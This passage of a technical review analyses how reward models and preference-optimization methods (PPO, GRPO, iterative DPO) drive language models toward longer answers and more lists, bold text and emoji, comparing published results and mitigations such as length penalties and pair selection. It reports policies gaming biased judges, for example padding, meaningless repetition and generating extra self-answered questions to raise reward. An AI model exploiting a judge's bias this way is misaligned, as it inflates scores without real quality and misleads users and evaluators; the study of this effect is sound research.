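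Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch from the second onward, they recorded the margin by which the preferred answer in each training pair outscored the other one. For most pairs the average margin stayed close to zero, meaning that the reward model never learned to tell the two answers apart. When the model confidently scored one answer higher, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the preferred one. Reward models seem to learn from a minority of pairs the easy rule that longer answers are better, and then apply it to the rest.

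The analysis doesn't show exactly when the preference forms, because it leaves out the first epoch as too noisy and averages the later ones. But the reward models used for PPO had trained for only one or two epochs and already showed the strong correlations above, so the preference must form within the first two epochs, possibly early in the first. To find out when, an investigator could save reward-model checkpoints during the first epoch and test each on pairs that differ only in length.

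### A production system

In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained a commercial Chinese-language assistant. They knew about the length problem and balanced their comparisons much as Singhal and colleagues did. They also subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from the reward, kept a KL penalty, and mixed in some supervised training. PPO ran for 600 to 800 iterations.

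| Average tokens | 6 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 255.3 | 305.6 |
| After PPO | 237.4 | 379.6 |
| After DPO | 427.5 | 410.9 |

The larger model's responses grew by about 75 tokens under PPO and 105 under DPO (rounded to 110 in the paper's text), so balancing had evidently not removed the pressure toward length. The smaller model's responses got slightly shorter under PPO, although the paper's text describes all the trained models as longer than the supervised ones. The table alone doesn't show why the same recipe changed length in opposite directions for the two models.

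The evidence of quality is better here than in the Singhal runs. In 400 comparisons by human annotators, the larger PPO model won 30%, the supervised model won 15%, and the rest were ties. The gains were largest in creative writing and almost absent in mathematics. Hou and colleagues concede that longer answers may explain part of the improvement in creative writing on their automatic test. But PPO also scored slightly higher than DPO on that test, 6.75 against 6.68, with shorter answers.

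These runs date from 2023 and 2024, and newer reward models may not produce the same growth in length. Fein and colleagues found in 2026 that several of them penalize padding, and a policy trained against one of these might well learn to write shorter responses. Much of the length research from 2025 and 2026 uses mathematics problems with checkable answers, so it can't show whether the growth persists under learned reward models. The same question comes up later, in runs with repeated rounds of DPO and with rubric rewards.

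### The shape of the growth

Both studies report length only before and after training, so they don't show whether it rose early, steadily or late. Most of the Singhal runs lasted 150 to 200 steps, and extending them to as many as 400 generally brought no further gain in reward or win rate. The policy's KL distance from the reference model usually fell during the second half of training. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came with length, which suggests that length stopped rising when reward did. This would fit an early rise followed by a plateau, though the evidence is indirect.

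The plateau probably had different causes on different datasets. Singhal and colleagues cut off training answers at 156 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD and at 256 on Stack. In the final test, the limit was 256 for all three datasets. Answers on Stack averaged 257 tokens, so practically all of them reached the limit, and Singhal and colleagues describe the policy as tending to write without end.

On WebGPT, the final average of 230 tokens is far above the training limit of 156, so by the end of the run many training answers were probably cut off before the reward model scored them. Text beyond the limit could not have earned any reward in training. The policy had presumably become less likely to stop, and kept going when the limit was higher. On RLCD, the average of 94 was well below both limits, so the KL penalty or the reward model itself is a more likely cause of the plateau.

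Open reproductions could supply the missing curves. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) repeated OpenAI's summarization work with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each. The code and trained models are public. Rerunning the code and recording length at every step would show the shape of the rise and how much it varies by chance.

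### Growth caused by the loss

Besides the judge's preference, averaging the loss over an answer's tokens can lengthen answers, as the background section explained.

In the clearest example, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it never solved, even with extensive sampling (*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*). Every answer earned the same reward of −0.5, so the reward did not favor any length, but answers still grew longer under PPO.

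Their explanation starts from how PPO assigns credit. The reward arrives at the last token, and PPO passes it back through the answer, usually multiplying it by a factor λ of 0.95 at each token. Only the last few dozen tokens receive much of it. Dividing the total by the number of tokens *T* gives an average loss of about

$$\mathcal{L}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where *R* is the reward minus the prediction network's estimate just before the end. If *R* is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. With a negative reward, longer answers have a lower loss. With a positive reward, shorter ones do.

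Fatemi and colleagues point out that loss fell as length rose in their run. This only weakly supports the mechanism, because the formula makes the loss smaller whenever answers get longer, whatever the cause. The growth under a constant reward is stronger evidence, because it shows that PPO can lengthen answers even when the reward doesn't favor length, at least for one small model on four problems.

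A second mechanism may contribute. Fatemi and colleagues prove that under GRPO, when an answer scores below average, lowering the probability of its final stop token reduces the loss. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to continue at that point. This could happen even without averaging over tokens.

GRPO gave the opposite result on unsolvable problems. When all answers in a group score the same, their advantages are zero, so only the KL penalty affects the update. The policy collapsed to answers of under 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty. On problems that the model sometimes solved, answers became shorter under both algorithms as accuracy improved.

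Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the averaging rule more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, giving one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise. One run used ordinary GRPO, and the other used Dr. GRPO, a version that divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. In both runs, length at first rose along with the reward. When the reward slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on the test problems.

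Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison changes two things at once. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer has more terms in its sum as well as a larger divisor, so the effect on the whole answer is less obvious than the effect on each token. The result is still in the direction predicted in both papers.

The size of the effect varies with the algorithm. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as minor in GRPO, because good and bad answers contribute about equally to each update. In GSPO, a related method that clips whole answers instead of single tokens, good answers dominate the updates and responses get shorter. *R²PO* (2026) measured a small change under GRPO on 100 school mathematics problems. Between an early checkpoint and the later model, correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones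 grew from 281 to 295.

### Telling the two causes apart

Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in five open PPO implementations, including TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used. Some of the growth in length that Singhal and colleagues attributed to the reward model could therefore have come from the loss.

Their own experiments suggest that the reward model was still a major cause. On Stack, changing only the reward model's training data turned a 54-token increase in answer length into a 55-token decrease. They also ran PPO with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and the answers did not get longer. If the loss alone had driven the growth, answers should have grown in these runs too.

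The DPO results support the same conclusion. DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers and doesn't average over tokens, yet it raised length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. This evidence doesn't establish how many of WebGPT's 130 extra tokens under PPO came from the loss.

The second run proposed earlier, which keeps the same judge but changes the averaging rule, would measure the loss's effect on length. Repeating both runs with a reward model that doesn't favor length would also measure the judge's effect.

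An easier test would be to add the same constant to every score. This leaves a Bradley–Terry reward model's preferences unchanged, but in Fatemi and colleagues' account, a constant that moves rewards from negative to positive should reverse the pressure on length. The test would work only if the code doesn't recenter the rewards or credits, and the effect might fade as the prediction network learns the new reward level.

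*RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared a simple fine-tuning method that used only correct answers with a version that also used incorrect ones. The version with incorrect answers produced longer outputs, as the loss explanation predicts.

Investigators can also plot the lengths of good and bad answers separately. A judge that favors length should lengthen the answers it scores highly, while the loss should mainly lengthen the low-scoring ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that under GRPO's averaging, one small model's incorrect answers were longer than its correct ones. But a gap at one point in training doesn't show that the loss caused it. Fatemi and colleagues found the same gap in models with and without reinforcement learning, including Microsoft's Phi-4, whose answers on a mathematics test averaged 1,107 tokens when wrong and 529 when correct.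 Harder problems may draw longer attempts. Investigators could attribute the gap to the loss only if it widened during training, and widened less under a different averaging rule.

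## Length across rounds of iterative preference optimization

Each round of iterative preference optimization usually uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, so the simple model predicts that length will keep growing, possibly by a constant factor per round. In 2024, several groups published lengths for each round, which allows a rough check.

### Three systems compared

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both policy and judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for DPO, and the updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round. The paper counts the supervised stage as iteration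 1, so its iterations 2 and 3 are rounds 1 and 2 in the table below.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds. To improve its judging, the model also compared pairs of its own gradings in the first two rounds and trained on the better ones. To limit length, they changed how response pairs were selected, and they ran the original self-rewarding method with the same change as a baseline.

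Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, used a separate, fixed judge, the reward model Starling-RM-34B. They trained the 7-billion-parameter OpenChat model for three rounds, once with plain DPO and once with a length penalty added from the second round on, so the table shows the same first-round results for both runs.

All figures come from AlpacaEval 2.0. Lengths are in characters, and the growth factor is the length divided by that of the previous round.

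| System | Round | Mean length | Growth factor | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Start | 1,092 | – | 9.9% | – |
| | 1 | 1,552 | 1.42 | 15.4% | – |
| | 2 | 2,552 | 1.64 | 20.4% | – |
| Self-Rewarding with length control | Start | 1,943 | – | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| | 1 | 1,983 | 1.02 | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| | 2 | 1,940 | 0.98 | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| | 3 | 1,967 | 1.01 | 34.6% | 34.9% |
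| | 4 | 2,005 | 1.02 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | Start | 1,943 | – | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| | 1 | 1,949 | 1.00 | 27.6% | 27.9% |
| | 2 | 2,001 | 1.03 | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| | 3 | 2,064 | 1.03 | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| | 4 | 2,003 | 0.97 | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| Iterative DPO, no penalty | Start | 1,376 | – | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| | 1 | 2,058 | 1.50 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| | 3 | about 5,600 | 1.65 per round | 57.6% | 45.5% |
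| Iterative DPO, length penalty | 2 | 1,938 | 0.94 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| | 3 | 2,045 | 1.06 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

Liu and colleagues do not state the unit of the unpenalized run's length of 5,600, and their penalty counts tokens. But *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says that AlpacaEval lengths are in characters, and both papers list the same 1,873 for GPT-4 Omni. The 5,600 is therefore in characters, so the run's final answers averaged roughly 900 English words, compared with about 350 for the GPT-4 baseline. The text of Liu and colleagues' paper gives the run's length-controlled win rate as 12%, while the results table lists 45.5%, with a raw win rate of 57.6%. The 12 is probably the percentage-point gap between the two rates in the table, because a length-controlled win rate of 12% would put the run below the untrained model.

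### Does the growth compound?

In both uncontrolled runs, length grew by more characters in later rounds than in the first. Self-Rewarding added 460 characters in its first round and 1,000 in its second. The unpenalized DPO run added 682 in its first round and an average of about 1,770 in each of the next two. The growth factor per round also rose, from 1.42 to 1.64 in Self-Rewarding and from 1.50 to an average of 1.65 in the DPO run.

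The rise in the factors may come from differences between the rounds. Yuan and colleagues trained on 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. Length grew by about 9% per thousand pairs in the first round and 7% in the second, which suggests that growth slowed slightly. This assumes that each round used all its pairs equally, but early stopping may have cut some rounds short. In the OpenChat run, the first round used existing answers from other models, while later rounds used the policy's own answers. Liu and colleagues also retuned β in each round, so the pull toward the reference model may have changed. The data can rule out growth by a constant amount per round, but there are too few rounds to establish growth by a constant factor.

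Uncontrolled growth can also be much slower. When Wu and colleagues repeated their fourth round without length control, answers grew by 5% in the self-rewarding version and 7% in the meta-rewarding one. The first three rounds had length control, so this test may understate the growth in a run without any. The starting model probably matters too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were already about 1,900 characters long before training, compared with about 1,100 for the supervised Llama 2 model. Shen and colleagues compared several base models and found that stronger ones generally had fewer length problems, while two versions of Mistral-7B had severe problems.

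These studies measure length only at the end of each round. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tracked length through a single DPO run in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, for two epochs on Anthropic's dataset of conversations ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. Within the first 10% of the first epoch, answers were almost twice as long as the supervised model's. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length and KL distance kept increasing. If later rounds follow the same pattern, much of each round's growth will occur near its start, so stopping the round a little early will not prevent it.

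### Quality during the growth

The length-controlled win rate of the unpenalized OpenChat run on AlpacaEval rose from 17.7% to 45.5%, which suggests that its answers improved even after a correction for length, but its scores on two other tests fell. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the raw win rate was 22.1% after one round of DPO and 18.1% after three. On MT-Bench, a graded test of 80 questions, the score fell from 6.50 to 6.41, below the untrained model's 6.59. Neither score is corrected for length, so a judge that favors length should have helped the longer answers. Liu and colleagues describe the answers as containing meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning. The AlpacaEval correction may also be unreliable here, because probably few of the answers were close to the baseline's length.

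There is no length-controlled figure for Self-Rewarding. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 instructions by hand, with three of them judging each pair blind. The later models had a larger lead over the supervised one, as they did when GPT-4 was the judge. But this comparison didn't correct for length either, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the results.

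### Is the judge the cause?

Wu and colleagues attribute the growth in length to the judge's preference for longer answers. Experiments that change the preference data support this. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained one model on pairs ranked by the size of the model that wrote each answer, and another on the same answers ranked by GPT-4o. The second model's answers were about 200 characters longer.

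*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports that length fell instead. Its prompts asked for about 300 characters, and the shorter text won in 68% of the pairs on which the judgments agreed. DPO on 240 pairs reduced the median length to 75 characters. Balancing lengths across the whole dataset did not help. When trained on pairs whose texts differed by at most 30 characters, the policy still wrote short texts (a median of 121 characters in the paper's table and 170 in its body text), because the favored colloquial style tends to be brief.

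The judge's preference is a weaker explanation for how much length grows. Shen and colleagues ran single rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B with 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers by many models. The trained policy's answers averaged 1,664 characters with GPT-4 as judge and 1,623 with PairRM, a small ranking model. When PairRM ranked the policy's own answers instead of other models' answers, the average rose to 2,198. Changing the source of the answers thus changed the average length by 575 characters, compared with 41 for changing the judge.

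### Answers too similar to rank

Shen and colleagues propose that the two answers in a preference pair are too similar when the policy writes both. Such pairs scored 0.86 on a measure of sentence similarity, compared with 0.64 for pairs written by other models. A reward model has trouble ranking such similar answers, but DPO still pushes the policy to separate them. They hypothesize that this causes excessively large updates and leads to long, less informative answers.

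Unreliable rankings don't explain why answers become longer rather than shorter, however. If PairRM chose at random, the longer answer would win half the time. Similarity could still amplify a weak preference for length that the judge already had. Suppose that length differences contribute a standard deviation of *a* to the gap in score between two answers, and unrelated quality differences contribute *q*. The correlation between the score gap and the length gap is then

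$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+q^2}}$$

With *a* = 0.2 and *q* = 1, the correlation is about 0.20. If the answers are so similar that *q* falls to 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.71, even though the judge's preference for length is unchanged. This would also fit the strong length correlations that Singhal and colleagues found among answers by the same policy.

The result may also arise because self-written answers are much more probable under the policy, with an average log probability of about −0.27 per token, compared with −1.14 for the winning answers by other models. Training on them directly changes text that the policy is likely to write, so any preference in the pairs may have a stronger effect. Isolating the effect of similarity would require comparing very similar self-written pairs with less similar ones, using the same judge.

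Dividing these total log probabilities by the per-token averages gives a length of roughly 400 tokens for both the winning and the losing self-written answers. That would mean that PairRM hardly favored longer answers here and that the DPO loss caused much of the growth in length. But the estimate divides one average by another, so it could easily miss a small difference in length.

### A length preference inside DPO

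Park and colleagues looked for a length preference in the reward that DPO implies,

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

On the answers in the preference dataset, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On the trained policy's own answers, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68. Singhal and colleagues found similar correlations in separate reward models. In the training data, human-preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the conversation dataset and 37.9 versus 35.2 in a summarization dataset. Plain DPO still produced answers about twice as long on average. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO, like a separate reward model, generalizes badly to answers unlike those it trained on.

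Part of this correlation may come from how the test works. When a policy samples its own next token, the expected value of log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The implied reward adds up these log ratios over the whole answer. If the policy differs from its reference model throughout an answer, its longer answers will tend to have higher implied rewards, even if DPO taught it only to be more polite. The preference dataset doesn't have this problem, because the policy didn't write those answers. Scoring unfamiliar answers from a third model would be a fairer test.

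*Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers, or beams, at each step instead of sampling. On the summarization task, a DPO policy produced extremely long answers when the search used more than five beams. But a search with four beams slightly shortened the penalized OpenChat model's answers, from 2,045 characters to 1,914, so the effect may depend on the model and the number of beams.

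The loss itself offers another suspect, because DPO adds up log probability ratios over all tokens, which gives long answers more room to create a large margin. *Limite 1B* (2026) therefore uses the average per token instead:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Changing the loss can affect length. *AdaDPO* (2026), which rebalances the updates from winning and losing answers, produced shorter answers than DPO in 12 of 16 combinations of learning rate and β, and had a higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16.

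But averaging over tokens doesn't reliably stop the growth. Shen and colleagues tested SimPO, which uses the average log probability, over several rounds of self-written answers. It produced much longer answers than the other objectives they tested. This makes it unlikely that summing over tokens is the main cause of runaway length. The result doesn't show that averaging is harmful, because SimPO also drops the reference model, which removes a restraint on the policy.

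The judge's preference is still the best explanation for the direction of the change, since answers became shorter when the judge preferred shorter ones. How much length changes also depends on the source of the answers, the loss and the starting model. The most useful missing experiment is to train a model for several rounds on its own answers, using a judge with no preference for length. If answers still grew longer, the loss would have to be the cause.

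### Adding a length term to the loss

Park and colleagues subtract α|*y*| from the reward, where |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens. For a winning answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a losing answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, the DPO loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)$$

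Here σ is the logistic function. The added term makes the policy learn less from pairs in which the longer answer wins. At the start of a round, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues used, a pair gets a weight of 0.12 if the winner is 100 tokens longer and 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

In the simple model, the penalty reduces the judge's bonus per token from *b* to *b* − α, so growth stops if α equals *b*. If the judge's bonus is instead *k* times the natural logarithm of length, each extra token adds less to the score as answers get longer, while the penalty per token stays the same. Repeated rounds then push length toward *k*/α tokens.

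In the conversation run, the policy trained with this term kept improving over two epochs. It ended with a higher win rate than plain DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL distance. In other runs, Park and colleagues found that when a larger β made plain DPO's answers similar in length to those of penalized policies, the penalized policies had win rates almost 20% higher on conversations and almost 15% higher on summaries. At the same β, win rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the penalized answers were much shorter.

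For OpenChat, the penalty cut the final response length from about 5,600 characters to 2,045. The length-controlled win rate rose from 45.5% to 50.5%, while the raw win rate fell from 57.6% to 50.3%. The penalty may also have reduced accuracy in mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. However, training on self-written answers also began in round 2, and Liu and colleagues give no GSM8K result for the unpenalized run, so either change could have caused the drop.

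The penalty also applies to useful text, and developers have to tune α for each setting. Park and colleagues used values between 0.005 and 0.5. In a later test with iterative DPO, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that this penalty shortened answers by only 6%, from 1,709 to 1,613, with almost no change in the AlpacaEval score. Subtracting a length penalty from the judge's reward shortened answers by about 1% and lowered the score from 13.1 to 12.2.

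Another approach is to correct the judge before it ranks the answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains the reward model to carry less information about length and then uses ordinary DPO. This gave a higher win rate and better control of length than adding a length term to the loss.

### Selecting pairs by length

Wu and colleagues leave the loss unchanged and use length to select the pairs. They treat all answers with scores near the top as equally good, and choose the shortest of them as the winner. The loser is the longest answer with a score near the bottom. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets the two ranges:

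$$\text{winner: } \big[(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},\;S_{\max}\big]\qquad \text{loser: } \big[S_{\min},\;(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}\big]$$

If the scores for a prompt run from 4.0 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the winner is the shortest answer with at least 4.48 points, and the loser is the longest with at most 4.32. Setting ρ to 0 turns the control off.

The fourth self-rewarding round shows the tradeoff:

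| ρ | Mean length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 lowered the raw win rate by about four points and raised the length-controlled win rate by one point. The method loses some of the judge's information because it ignores score differences within each range. Discarding answers over 2,500 characters worked worse, with a raw win rate of 33.3% and a length-controlled win rate of 32.9%.

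The right setting also depends on the system. Meta-Rewarding needed a ρ of 0.4 in its fourth round to keep answers near 2,000 characters; at 0.3 they averaged 2,127. After two rounds of training, the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers had also risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, leaving less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues also found that the model preferred longer gradings when it compared its own, so they filtered out pairs in which the winning grading was too long.

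### Using agreement with the reference model

Shen and colleagues compare the judge's ranking with the reference model's probabilities. Write *s*<sub>θ</sub> for the log of the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probability under the policy, and *s*<sub>ref</sub> for the same quantity under the reference model. Their objective, AIPO, is

$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\big(s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

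When α and λ are both zero, this is ordinary DPO. A positive α gives more weight to pairs in which the reference model also assigns the winner a higher probability than the loser. The last term raises the winner's probability directly. Shen and colleagues added it because the new weighting alone lowered the probability of both answers, which could make training unstable.

The weighting also acts as an indirect length penalty. Long answers have lower total probabilities, so *s*<sub>ref</sub> tends to be positive when the winner is shorter. Its correlation with the difference in length was −0.47. But the effect on any one pair is small. With β = 0.1, α = 0.05 and 0.27 units of log probability per token, a winner that is 100 tokens shorter raises the pair's initial weight from 0.50 to about 0.53. The explicit length term in the OpenChat run raised it to 0.88.

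Published results on answer length are mixed. On Mistral-7B, AIPO's answers averaged 2,423 characters, with a length-controlled win rate of 29.6%. In the same comparison, an earlier model from the company Snorkel, which *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes as the product of three rounds of iterative DPO, averaged 2,736 characters and won 26.4%. SPPO, the self-play method introduced in that paper, averaged 2,163 characters and won 28.5%. AIPO's answers were shorter than SPPO's on Llama-3-8B but longer on Gemma-2-9B, with higher length-controlled win rates on both. For each method, Shen and colleagues report the round with the highest raw win rate on Arena-Hard, which may favor longer answers.

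AIPO needs no length target, but it has two extra parameters to tune, which can be difficult. After the collapse to 75 characters, *Grounding Language Models in Speech* added a similar term, the winner's average log probability, to the DPO objective. A weight of 0.1 brought the median length back to 156 characters. A weight of 0.3 brought it to 173 but removed the speaking style that the training was supposed to teach.

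### Runaway length in 2025 and 2026

Iterative DPO still produces very long answers with newer models. *MaPPO* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with iterative DPO had a raw win rate of 57.0% on AlpacaEval and a length-controlled win rate of 33.8%. This 23-point gap is almost twice that of the unpenalized OpenChat run. The Qwen model's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens according to the paper, though the unit is probably characters, as is usual for AlpacaEval. The paper's method, also called MaPPO, adjusts each update by the difference in the judge's scores. It raised the length-controlled win rate to 39.1%, but answers still averaged about 3,100.

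Later rounds can also reduce quality, as measured after correcting for length. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the length-controlled win rate of iterative DPO against GPT-4.1-nano peaked at 28.7% in round 2 and fell to 23.4% in round 3. Using an average of the earlier models as the reference raised the round 3 result to 31.6%, and using learned weights for those models raised it to 38.8%. This suggests that the usual practice of replacing the reference with the latest policy contributes to the decline. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) had already found a similar drop in length-controlled win rate, from 21.8% in round 2 to 16.9% in round 3, for a Llama-3-8B policy that graded its own answers. According to the paper, reusing the same prompts in every round may have made the drop worse.

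Some newer self-rewarding methods try to keep the two answers in a pair distinct. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) observes that a model's answers all tend to score highly after several rounds. Its method therefore takes the losing answers from an earlier model, and this change accounts for most of its improvement over ordinary self-rewarding. The result supports the idea that similar pairs make poor training data, but higher win rates alone don't show that similarity causes length growth.

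Responses also grow longer outside repeated DPO. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO raised the average response of a company's in-house assistant from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian-language test. GRPO with only a reward model's score made the problem worse, as the policy began generating additional questions and answering them. The developers then strengthened the KL penalty and reduced the reward based on how far a response's length differed from that of a larger Qwen model's response.

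*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives similar numbers for Qwen3-8B. Under GRPO with a reward model, average response length on Arena-Hard grew throughout training, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Learned reward models can therefore still cause runaway length, even though some newer ones penalize padding in tests. With the paper's method of rescaling the reward, length rose at first and then fell as performance stabilized, ending at an average of 1,178 tokens. The Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

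## Lists, bold text and emoji across checkpoints

Studies usually record formatting as the percentage of answers that contain at least one list, bold phrase or emoji. In the simple model, this percentage rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens as it nears 100%, a ceiling that length doesn't have. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested how strongly judges prefer these patterns and then trained policies against some of the judges.

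### Which formats judges prefer

For each pattern, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 answers that contained it and had judges compare them with versions without it. The table gives the formatted version's win rate, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic (writes its verdict) | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
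| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities separately) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX (Bradley–Terry reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr-Beta (implied DPO reward) | 37.5% | 82% | 26.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo's preference for lists is milder than the reported 75.75% win rate for lists suggests, because it called 53% of the list pairs a tie. The paper's own breakdown into wins and ties gives a win rate of 71%. Still, GPT-4 Turbo picked the version without a list in only 2.5% of pairs, and it never picked the version without emoji.

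Nearly all the judges favor bold text, but they disagree sharply about emoji. A policy's use of emoji could therefore rise under one judge and fall under another. Preference data shows the same disagreement. When GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval answers, 1.6% of the preferred answers and 1.0% of the rejected ones contained emoji. In votes by Chatbot Arena users, the figures were 0.07% for preferred answers and 0.62% for rejected ones. These answers come from different models, so differences in quality may explain part of the gap.

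A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed every pair in which either answer contained one of the patterns, which left 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on these chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the version with a list won (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 500 pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

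### Lists first, then bold text

For their main training runs, Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised version of Llama 3 8B that used almost no bold text. The DPO runs used a reward model with planted preferences for bold text and lists as the judge. The policy generated five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Offline DPO trained on all the prompts at once, while iterative DPO split them into three rounds of about 19,000 prompts, with a new reference model each round. A further run used PPO.

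The table also includes two models that other groups trained from the same supervised model, using reward models fitted to more preference data. The last column is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
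| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Lists and bold text both increased in every run, but their mix varied widely. OpenRLHF's policy used many lists and little bold text, while RLHFlow's used a lot of both. RLHFlow's policy also ended with more bold text than the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained against a deliberately biased judge, so planted data isn't necessary for this growth.

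The iterative run is the best evidence for the order in which the patterns rose. Zhang and colleagues report that after its first round, the policy used lists and bold text about as much as the offline DPO policy did. If we use the offline figures as an estimate for that round, the use of lists rose by about 18 percentage points and bold text by only 4. Over the next two rounds together, lists rose by about 11 points and bold text by 23.

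Whether lists or bold text began to increase first depends partly on how growth is measured. Bold text started in about three of AlpacaEval's 805 answers, so an elevenfold increase brought it to only 4%. In log-odds, bold text rose by about 2.5 in the first round and lists by about 0.8. Lists were the first to rise by ten percentage points, but bold text doubled in the first round and lists only by the third.

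Under the simple model, a constant preference adds the same amount to the log-odds in every round. The log-odds of bold text rose by about 2.5 in the first round but only about 2.1 over the next two combined, so growth seems to have slowed on this scale. However, the first-round figure is an estimate, and the rounds may not have reached their optimum.

The comparison also suggests that fresh answers matter more than the number of training pairs. Offline DPO used three times as many pairs as the first iterative round and produced about the same amount of formatting. Formatting increased further when the updated policy wrote new answers for the judge to rank. By then more answers contained bold text, so the judge could reward it more often. Replacing the reference model each round may also have contributed.

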